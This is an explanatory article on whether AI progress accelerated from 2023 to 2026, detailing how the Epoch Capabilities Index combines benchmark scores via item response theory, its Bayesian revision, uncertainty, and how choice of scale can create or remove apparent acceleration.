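# Is AI Progress Accelerating? How to Read Composite Capability Indices, 2023 to 2026

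## What it means to say that AI progress is accelerating

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write text and computer code have improved every year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It is harder to establish whether the pace of improvement has changed. The usual tool for measuring it is a composite capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score so that models from different years can be plotted on the same graph. The main public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

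Researchers have given three answers. The simplest is that the best scores have risen along a single straight line since 2023, with some noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of capability and found that one followed this pattern. It was an index of results on WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures, including the ECI, were better fitted by two straight lines, with a steeper one starting in 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described the best scores since that change as a straight line.

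The newest answer is that progress has sped up again since late 2025. It rests largely on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace. This estimate covers only one developer and may not hold for the industry.

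### Why a single test cannot settle it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A benchmark is useful only while models get some of the tasks right and some wrong. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a specialised coding model that Alibaba released 18 months later, scores within a point of that, although the two models' ECI scores differ by about six points. Models of different ability can also score the same at the bottom of the range. On a set of mock papers for the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, GPT-4 and Google's much weaker Gemma 2 9B both score 1%.

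A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer be used to distinguish them. Epoch AI estimates that this usually takes one to three years. Scores on the mock AIME rose faster than that once they began to improve, covering most of the range in 15 months. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 6% in May 2024, o1-mini 47% in September, o1 73% in December, and GPT-5 91% in August 2025.

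Percentages also mislead about pace while a benchmark is still in use. Epoch AI describes the relation between a model's capability and its score as an S-curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Suppose a developer's models gain the same amount of capability every year. Their yearly scores on one benchmark might be 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98%. Someone who saw only the first three scores would wrongly report a dramatic speed-up, and someone who saw only the last three would wrongly report a slowdown.

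So a curve from 2023 to 2026 has to combine easy benchmarks for early models with hard ones for later models. Models tested on both kinds let us link them. For example, GPT-4's scores on GSM8K and the mock AIME show how much harder the mock AIME is, and a statistical model can link about 40 benchmarks in this way.

### The vocabulary of a trend

Most arguments about pace concern the frontier, the highest index score reached by any model released up to a given date. Most releases do not raise it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on November 24, 2025, had an ECI score just under 150, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153 six days earlier. Only 13 models raised the frontier between September 2024 and June 2026, by Epoch AI's September count. Claims that the pace has changed therefore rest on fewer data points than the graphs show.

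AI progress is accelerating if the yearly rate of gain on a stated scale is rising. A frontier that gains 14 points every year for a decade is improving quickly but not accelerating. The scale matters because the same models can follow a straight line on one scale and a steep curve on another. For example, steady growth on an index like the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon, as the forum user dprkay points out in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A breakpoint is the date at which a fitted trend changes slope.

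Epoch AI links the 2024 breakpoint to reasoning models, which developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more reward. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming.

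The label "reasoning models" is imprecise. Over the same few months, developers also let models use more computation on each answer and put more reinforcement learning into the later stages of training. Epoch AI, which uses the label, says it cannot cleanly separate these changes, so "reasoning models caused the step-up" is shorthand for all of them together.

### A jump, a change of slope and a rising slope

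People use "acceleration" to mean at least three different things. To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose the frontier has been gaining 10 points a year, and then something changes between year 2 and year 3.

| Shape of the curve | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady line, for comparison | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
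| One-off jump | 100 | 110 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 10, 20, 10, 10 |
| Lasting change of slope | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 10, 20, 20, 20 |
| Slope that keeps rising | 100 | 110 | 130 | 160 | 200 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |

After a one-off jump, progress returns to its old pace, and the frontier stays 10 points, or one year's progress, above the steady line. A single unusually large training run could cause this. A lasting change of slope needs a continuing cause, such as a better training method that developers can keep scaling up. If the slope keeps rising, each year's gain is larger than the last, as one would expect if better models helped their developers build the next ones faster.

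In year 3 the three accelerating series all stand at 130, and in each the latest gain is double the one before. An observer that year could correctly say that progress was twice as fast as a year earlier without knowing which series they were looking at. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's result in similar words, which on their own fit any of the three. The series diverge in year 4 of the table, but with real models it takes longer to tell them apart because real scores have error bars of several points.

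Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored above trend in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd set out several possible reasons, including three that would not change the slope of the trend. The result might be a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might simply have caught up. Or the company might have raised its training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring later capabilities forward but which it could not repeat at the same rate.

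More data points were available by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with different trend lines, a jump at Mythos together with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well. This combination is plausible and has a precedent, as Epoch AI's April report found that reasoning models brought both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

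A jump can also happen gradually. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* offers a reading of METR's data in which progress stalled after GPT-4, rose quickly while developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. While such a rise was under way, nobody could have distinguished it from a permanent change in the rate of progress.

Repeated changes of slope are hard to distinguish from a continuously rising slope. As dprkay notes, several straight lines, each steeper than the last, are much the same as a curve. If the slope increased once in 2024 and again in late 2025, the record starts to look like a curve. But two increases are weak evidence of a continuing process, since they could have unrelated causes.

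The result also depends on which trend shapes are compared. In December 2025 Epoch AI compared a single straight line with two joined ones and did not test smooth exponential growth, so a gradual acceleration could only have shown up as a breakpoint. Its April 2026 report tried eight shapes, including several that bend continuously upwards. A separate line for reasoning models did best across the three measures that had sped up, but on any one of them some of the upward-bending curves also did well. The data to that point could show that the pace had risen, but they gave much weaker evidence about whether it was still rising.

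### What depends on the difference

Forecasts depend most directly on which of these patterns holds. By year 8 of the invented series, the steady line reaches 170, the jump 180, the changed slope 230 and the rising slope 380. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) has the subtitle "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The forecast of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, depends mostly on the opening condition, which assumes a slope that keeps rising.

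In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's estimate. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. The most bullish of them had put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. All of them now think it likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They report that METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In the invented units, the new slope would be between 13 and 30 points a year, which is a very wide range on which to base a forecast.

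Some safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say what precautions they will take as their models improve, now also refer to the pace of progress. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models able to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The version in force since July 2026, as Cotra describes it, sets a numerical test. The test is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

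"Sustained" keeps a brief surge out of the baseline, and "fastest" affects how high the threshold is. Anthropic uses an internal index, but the ECI can illustrate the effect. Epoch AI's September figures show a rise of 6 points a year for models that came before reasoning models and 14 for those since. Doubling the earlier rate gives a threshold of 12 points a year, which the industry has already passed, while doubling the later rate gives 28. A developer that treats 2024 as a one-time jump would therefore set a different threshold from one that treats it as the start of a new rate.

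Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, and she quotes the company's statement in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The consequences of crossing are fairly modest. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which covers the version of the policy that introduced the current structure, explains that at the automated-research threshold the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap covering areas such as security and alignment.

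A further claim is that AI is speeding up AI research. Epoch AI has proposed watching a capability index for signs of this, and in simulations with synthetic data its method reliably detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Those simulations had a single clean breakpoint. Epoch AI warns that a real acceleration might be gradual, a case its method does not yet handle directly. A steeper slope also doesn't show what caused it. Reinforcement learning can explain the 2024 step-up without any contribution from AI to the research, and a later step-up could have a similarly ordinary cause.

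Choosing between the three answers takes several steps, and the order matters because an early mistake carries through to the end. The first step is to build the scale, and the second is to check whether the scale itself bends or straightens the curve. The third is to fit trends to the frontier and check them against other kinds of measures, such as time horizons or pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training). The newest models then need separate attention, because the choice between a jump and a new slope depends on a handful of points at the end of the series. Next, Anthropic's curve has to be separated from the industry's, because the case for a second step-up depends heavily on that one company. The last step is to examine the leads between developers, since a single developer pulling ahead can raise the frontier while all the others improve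 at their old pace.

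## How an index turns many benchmark scores into one number

The statistical model behind the ECI comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by five researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI developer. They wanted to compare AI models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Google DeepMind funded the research, and the index ranks its models. But according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, the ECI is an independent product over which Epoch AI has full rights.

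The method adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. Examiners estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from everyone's answers. Ho and colleagues do the same with AI models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions. They use average scores because results on individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks.

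### The curve that links capability to score

Each AI model has one hidden number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where e is about 2.718. The result always lies between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is one half, so a benchmark's difficulty is simply the capability at which a model gets 50%.

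Ho and colleagues started from a cruder picture, in which scores stay at zero while the benchmark is too hard, then rise in a straight line with capability until it becomes too easy. The S-curve is a smooth version of this. Earlier research had also found rough S-curves when plotting benchmark scores against time or training compute.

The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If every task on a benchmark were about equally hard, a small gain in capability would take a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallower curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, assigning both a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale for the comparison.

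| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at separating two models that are both near 145, but it stops being useful sooner. A frontier that gains 14 points a year crosses ARC-AGI's 20-to-80% range in about 11 months and WeirdML's in two and a half years.

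The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* treats each benchmark as a measuring instrument whose precision depends on its slope, its difficulty and its noise, meaning how far real scores scatter around the curve. Even a benchmark with a steep curve measures capability imprecisely if equally capable models get very different scores on it.

### Fitting the curve to the scores

Nobody can observe the capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, but there are about five for each number estimated.

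A program chooses the values by least squares. It starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the actual scores and the scores the formula gives. This usually takes a few seconds.

Because errors are measured in percentage points, a one-point miss counts the same at 99% as at 50%, even though it corresponds to a much larger difference in capability at 99%, where the S-curve is flat. A model's capability estimate can therefore change a lot without adding much to the total squared error from benchmarks it has nearly saturated, so its position is largely determined by the benchmarks on which it scores in the middle of the range.

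The researchers also add L2 regularisation, a penalty that grows with the squares of the fitted values, and set its strength to 0.1. Without it, a model that scored 100% on everything would have no finite best estimate, because a higher capability would always fit slightly better. The penalty also shifts all the estimates slightly, which matters most for models with few informative scores.

The fit uses no release dates or training compute figures, so the model does not assume in advance that the frontier will follow a straight line or bend in 2024.

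The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 1.60.

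The ECI relabels such a scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 0.84 units between them become 20 points, or about 23.8 points per unit. GPT-4, which is 0.21 units below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 125. Like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, this changes the numbers on the axis but not whether a trend is straight or curved.

### How two models with no test in common end up on one scale

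An invented example shows how the linking works. Model A is old and was tested only on an easy benchmark, while Model C is new and was tested only on a hard one. Model B was tested on both, and its score on the easy benchmark is already close to the maximum.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | 98% | 27% |
| Model C | not taken | 73% |

Four scores are too few to estimate the slopes, so suppose that both are 0.2 per point, close to ARC-AGI's. Let the easy test have a difficulty of 100, which fixes the origin. Turning the formula around gives the distance between a model and a benchmark:

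C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, 100. Model B scores 98% on the easy test, which puts it 19.5 points higher, at 119.5. It scores 27% on the hard test, which puts it 5 points below that test's difficulty, so that difficulty is about 124.4. Model C scores 73% on the hard test, which puts it 5 points above that, at 129.4. Models A and C are therefore 29.4 points apart, even though they took no test in common. The formula also predicts the missing results. Model A would get under 1% on the hard test, and model C would get almost everything right on the easy one.

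The result depends heavily on model B's 98% on the easy test, which is saturated. If B had scored 99%, its capability would be 123.0 and model C's would rise to 132.9. If B had scored 97%, model C's would be 127.3. A change of one percentage point in B's score on the easy test therefore moves the distance between the oldest and newest models by 2 to 3.5 index points. The same change on the hard test would move it by only about a quarter of an index point. The distance between B and C does not depend on the easy test.

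The real index has many models in B's position, so no single score matters this much. But the same weakness affects comparisons across years. The index links early models to recent ones partly through tests that the models in between had nearly saturated, so the gap in capability between 2023 and 2026 models is harder to measure than the gap between two models released a few months apart.

### What goes into the published index

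The index now combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, according to its *FAQ*. Every result has to fit on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out leaderboards that rank models by head-to-head votes.

The scores come from three kinds of source. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, with the same set-up for each model. The five it ran for the Rosetta Stone paper included SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI takes other scores from benchmark maintainers and independent leaderboards. For older benchmarks, it also uses scores that developers reported for their own models.

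A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included. The paper used this minimum, and the researchers found that varying it made little difference. The current rule also requires at least four of the scores to lie between 10% and 90%. Otherwise, a model that had taken only very easy and very hard tests could qualify with almost no information about its position. Once a model qualifies, Epoch AI also keeps its scores outside that range.

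Models also have settings, such as how long they may reason before answering. According to the news site Aigazine, Epoch AI used to score these configurations separately but switched in 2026 to using each model's strongest result across all of them. One Epoch AI dataset with separate configurations lists OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 142.0 on its medium setting, while the September 2026 table lists the model once, at 145.9. Other revisions may explain part of that 3.9-point gap.

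Epoch AI used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the September scores. It drew results at random from the real dataset to make a new one, in which some results appeared more than once and others were missing, then refitted the whole index. It did this 500 times. A 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the resulting scores.

Most claims about progress since 2023 start from GPT-4, whose score has a wide interval. The March 2023 version scores 126.19, with an interval from 120.78 to 130.06. That is a range of more than 9 points, compared with less than 3 for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.92, about four points below the March version, but the two intervals overlap, so the drop is weak evidence that the model got worse.

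This uncertainty greatly affects the estimate of the early pace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and scores 130 by definition. On GPT-4's central estimate, the frontier gained about 3 points a year between the two. Across GPT-4's interval, the gain ranges from zero to about 7 points a year. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year for models before reasoning models depends less on GPT-4 because it comes from a line fitted to ten models, but GPT-4 is the only one of the ten from 2023.

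The anchors also affect the intervals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have none, because every refit sets them to 130 and 150, which shifts their uncertainty to the other scores. GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.48, has one 6.4 points wide. If a refit changes the estimated distance between the two anchors, the whole scale stretches or shrinks, and models far outside the range from 130 to 150 move the most.

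### The Bayesian update of November 2026

On November 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced a new method for calculating the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that their colleagues Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry had "just updated" the method, so the change happened that day or shortly before. The September table and its trend of 14 points a year use the old method and data from September 1.

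Epoch AI kept the S-curve and the anchors but changed how it estimates the values and their uncertainty. It previously found the single best-fitting set of values and used the bootstrap to estimate how much that set varied. It now uses a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of possible values and uses the scores to calculate how probable each combination is. Epoch AI's program normally draws 4,000 plausible combinations, converts each to the ECI scale, and reports a model's average over all the draws as its score. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws.

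Before the program takes any scores into account, it assumes that a model's capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a very wide range. It estimates the typical slope and noise level across benchmarks from the data. A benchmark with few results therefore gets values closer to the typical ones, unless its own scores are clearly different. The underlying scale now depends on all the benchmarks together, and WinoGrande no longer has a special role in setting it.

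*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The share of draws in which one model scores higher than another estimates the probability that it is more capable. Bogaart and her co-authors report a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The first figure leaves a 28% chance that the order is wrong, which a ranking by central scores alone would not show.

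After the update, a point is still one-twentieth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, and Bogaart and colleagues say that no frontier model's score changed notably. At the pace Epoch AI estimated in September, one point is about 26 days of progress. A one-point shift hardly affects a comparison across three years, but it matters more when someone compares a November score with one from September and treats the whole difference as a gain.

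The new method also treats nearly perfect scores differently. Each benchmark has its own noise level, written σ, and the expected scatter around an expected score μ is

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

When σ is 0.1, the scatter is 10 percentage points for a model expected to score 50% and 2 points for one expected to score 99%. A one-point miss near the maximum therefore counts for more than the same miss in the middle, whereas least squares weighted the two equally.

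Epoch AI uses a probability distribution that cannot produce scores of exactly 0 or 100%, so it enters a zero as 0.1% and a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected to this choice six days after the announcement, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Suppose a model gets everything right on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a σ of 0.1. If Epoch AI entered the result as 99%, the capability that best fits this score alone would be about 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty. At 99.9% it would be about 21 points above, and at 99.99% about 23. The model's other scores reduce the effect, and the rule about four scores between 10% and 90% guarantees that there are some. But frontier models get the most perfect scores, so the problem is likely to be greatest at the end of the series, where people look for a new acceleration.

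### Errors that the intervals do not cover

The intervals mainly show how much the scores depend on which results are available. They do not correct for errors that push many results in the same direction.

Developers may publish only favorable results for their models, and Epoch AI accepts that relying on these reports alone could bias the index. It therefore adds its own evaluations and those of independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the result is good. This reduces bias more for recent models than for early ones. Data on early models are sparse, and Epoch AI partly filled the gap with old benchmarks, using scores that developers reported themselves. If those scores are too high, the index places the models of 2023 too high and understates the progress that followed.

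Training aimed at particular benchmarks is harder to deal with. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test, which raises the model's score by more than its general ability. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates some models for this reason. It adds that there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, open-weight models could be further behind the best closed models than the index shows.

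Using 41 benchmarks limits the effect of inflated scores if a developer targets only two or three of them. Ho and colleagues also left out systems built around a single test, such as the many specialised set-ups for SWE-bench Verified. Neither step helps much if developers target most of the popular benchmarks. Based on the published slopes, a gain of 10 percentage points in the middle of the range corresponds to about 2 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML. If scores were inflated by a similar amount on every benchmark, a model's ECI would rise by a few points.

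Inflated scores can make progress appear to accelerate only if the inflation changes over time. If every developer had inflated its scores by 3 points throughout, the index would be too high but its slope would be right. If the inflation grew from nothing to 3 points within one year, it would add 3 points to that year's apparent gain, a fifth of the pace Epoch AI reported in September. The index alone doesn't show how large this effect is, so it is worth comparing the index with measures that developers have less opportunity to target.

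Reducing a model to one number also causes errors. The fitted formula explains an average of 81% of the variation in results for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Some of the unexplained variation follows a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where a model has to work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. A developer that concentrates on programming can therefore look further behind on the index than its customers would expect.

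The mix of benchmarks affects the result too. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, the areas where reinforcement learning works best. An index that gave other kinds of work more weight might show a smaller step-up in 2024. The weights are also partly accidental. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count about twice as much without changing any model's answers.

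Finally, a model's score can change after publication even if nobody tests it again, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together. New benchmarks are especially likely to cause this, since a test's difficulty is hard to estimate when even the best models get almost nothing right. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest tests are somewhat too high. As stronger models arrive, those estimates change, and so do the capability scores that depend on them.

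The table shows roughly how large the revisions are by comparing the paper's capability estimates, converted to ECI points, with Epoch AI's scores from nine months later, before the Bayesian update.

| Model | Paper of December 2025, converted | ECI of September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 120.2 | 119.5 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 | +1.2 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 | −1.7 |
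| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.8 | 141.8 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 | +2.3 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 | +1.5 |
| o3-mini | 141.4 | 141.5 | +0.1 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 | +0.4 |

Scores for the 15 models that the paper lists besides the two anchors changed by just under one point on average. That is reassuring about the overall scale, but small changes can add up over a short period. Between o1-mini in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025, the frontier gained 8.3 points in the paper's figures and 10.4 in the later figures. The measured pace over those seven months rose by a quarter, although both models were already public when the paper appeared. A claim that progress has sped up should therefore rest on scores from a single version of the index, and preferably hold in more than one version.

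## Why the choice of scale can create or remove an acceleration

Exact results for every model on every benchmark would largely determine the order of the models, but the distances between them would still depend on the S-curve that Epoch AI assumes in its formula. Any claim about pace relies on those distances, because it compares one year's gain with another's.

### Order and distance

An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring the gaps between them. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, since second place may be a tenth of a second or a minute behind first. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, because the increase from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the increase from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as hours, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

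Measuring a yearly rate of gain requires at least an interval scale, and Epoch AI treats the ECI as one. Epoch writes that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the benchmark data cannot support this claim.

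The ECI formula uses an S-curve to relate benchmark scores to capability, so a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Under the cruder straight-line model that Ho and colleagues started from, the second gain is about a third smaller. They tried both, and Lewis notes that the fits were almost identical, each explaining between 86% and 87% of the variation in scores. The data can therefore barely distinguish between the two, though the choice would not change the overall picture much.

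### One set of scores, three trends

Stretching the axis unevenly can give a rising series almost any shape. The table shows six frontier scores from Epoch AI's September data, relabeled in three ways. All the scales rank the models in the same order and have the same first and last values.

| Frontier model | ECI | Steady scale | Slowing scale | Accelerating scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 126.2 | 126.2 | 126.2 |
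| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 140.4 | 148.9 | 131.8 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 145.9 | 153.0 | 136.9 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 153.1 | 157.4 | 146.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 | 157.0 | 159.6 | 152.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 162.5 | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| Points per year, first interval | 3.0 | 11.2 | 17.9 | 4.4 |
| Points per year, last interval | 15.0 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 20.7 |

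The steady scale labels each score by the date the frontier reached it. If f is the share of the 39 months that had passed by then, the label is 126.2 + 36.3f. The slowing scale replaces f with its square root, and the accelerating scale replaces f with f squared. The same method works for any series in which every score is higher than the last.

No benchmark result could refute these scales, because each predicts exactly the same scores as the ECI once every benchmark's curve is stretched to match. The stretched curves no longer share an S-shape, so the argument against the new scales depends on preferring simple curves.

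The ECI has one clear advantage over the relabelled scales, which depend on the release dates. Epoch AI's fit ignores those dates, so its curve was not chosen to produce a particular trend. A bend in the ECI is therefore at least some evidence of a bend in capability.

### The same four models on five scales

People usually plot AI progress on a few familiar scales, and these also give conflicting results. The next table compares four of the same models. The percentages are Epoch AI's results on the mock AIME. The last column compares the yearly pace of progress from o1 to GPT-5 with the pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1.

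| Scale | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | GPT-5 | Change of pace after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME, percent correct | 1 | 7 | 73 | 91 | down 79% |
| Mock AIME, log-odds | −4.6 | −2.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | down 72% |
| ECI points | 126.2 | 130.0 | 142.7 | 150.0 | down 55% |
| Time horizon, doublings since GPT-4 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.8 | down 55% |
| Time horizon, hours | 0.11 | 0.19 | 1.1 | 3.0 | up 65% |

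The time horizons here are converted from ECI scores, not measured. The conversion is based on the assumptions that a 5-point increase in the ECI corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon and that GPT-5's horizon is three hours, roughly what a formula from Ho and colleagues gives.

Percent correct shows the sharpest slowdown, partly because only 27 percentage points remained to be gained after o1. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong, remove that ceiling by stretching both ends of the range, so going from 91% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 91%. The ECI method would reproduce the log-odds scale, apart from its zero and unit, if it used only one benchmark, but it uses about 40, so no single benchmark has that much influence.

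The last two rows describe the same time horizons, but one shows a slowdown and the other a speed-up. The horizon doubled about 2.5 times in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and about 1.5 times in the nearly eight months between o1 and GPT-5. The later doublings started from a longer horizon, so they added more hours.

Few people would accept a time horizon in hours as a direct measure of capability. Lewis gives a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

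Lewis suggests that the exponential growth comes from the people whose working times define the scale. The time a person needs rises exponentially as tasks get harder, and a more capable person needs a roughly constant fraction of that time. On tasks taken from maintaining its own code, METR found that its engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had recruited, though it would be odd to call the engineers ten times as capable. On this view, the logarithm of the time horizon tracks capability more closely than the horizon in hours does. Lewis also considers the opposite view, that time matters because employers pay for labour by the hour. A doubling of the horizon might then mean roughly a doubling of usefulness.

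### Converting ECI points into doublings

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points appeared to correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The doubling time in months is therefore 60 divided by the number of points gained per year.

Epoch AI estimated that the frontier gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. These rates correspond to a doubling every 7.5 months and every 4 months. The first doubling time is close to the 196 days, or about 7 months, that METR (2026) reported for 2019 to 2025, although that period includes a year and a half after the change. The September estimates of 6 and 14 points a year correspond to doubling times of 10 months and 4.3 months.

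Linear growth in ECI points therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon, measured in hours. At a steady 14 points a year, the time horizon would grow almost 50-fold in two years. If the ECI grew exponentially, the time horizon would grow faster than any exponential.

The 5-point rule agrees fairly well with the fit by Ho and colleagues, who related their capability estimates to the time horizon by

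time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

A doubling of the time horizon requires C to rise by 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points. This rate may not stay the same over time. Epoch AI found that the ECI sped up by 90% in 2024 and the time horizon by only 40%. With a fixed conversion rate, both would have sped up by the same percentage. If both figures are right, a doubling corresponded to 5 points before the change and nearly 7 after it. But the rate was lower between the two Claude models. Opus 4.6 scores 5 points above Opus 4.5 on the ECI, and its time horizon is 1.3 doublings longer, which is less than 4 points per doubling.

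Much of this disagreement may be noise, since both measures have wide error bars. The rule can turn an ECI trend into an approximate doubling time, but it is too imprecise to show whether the pace has changed by a third.

### The argument that capability has no good scale

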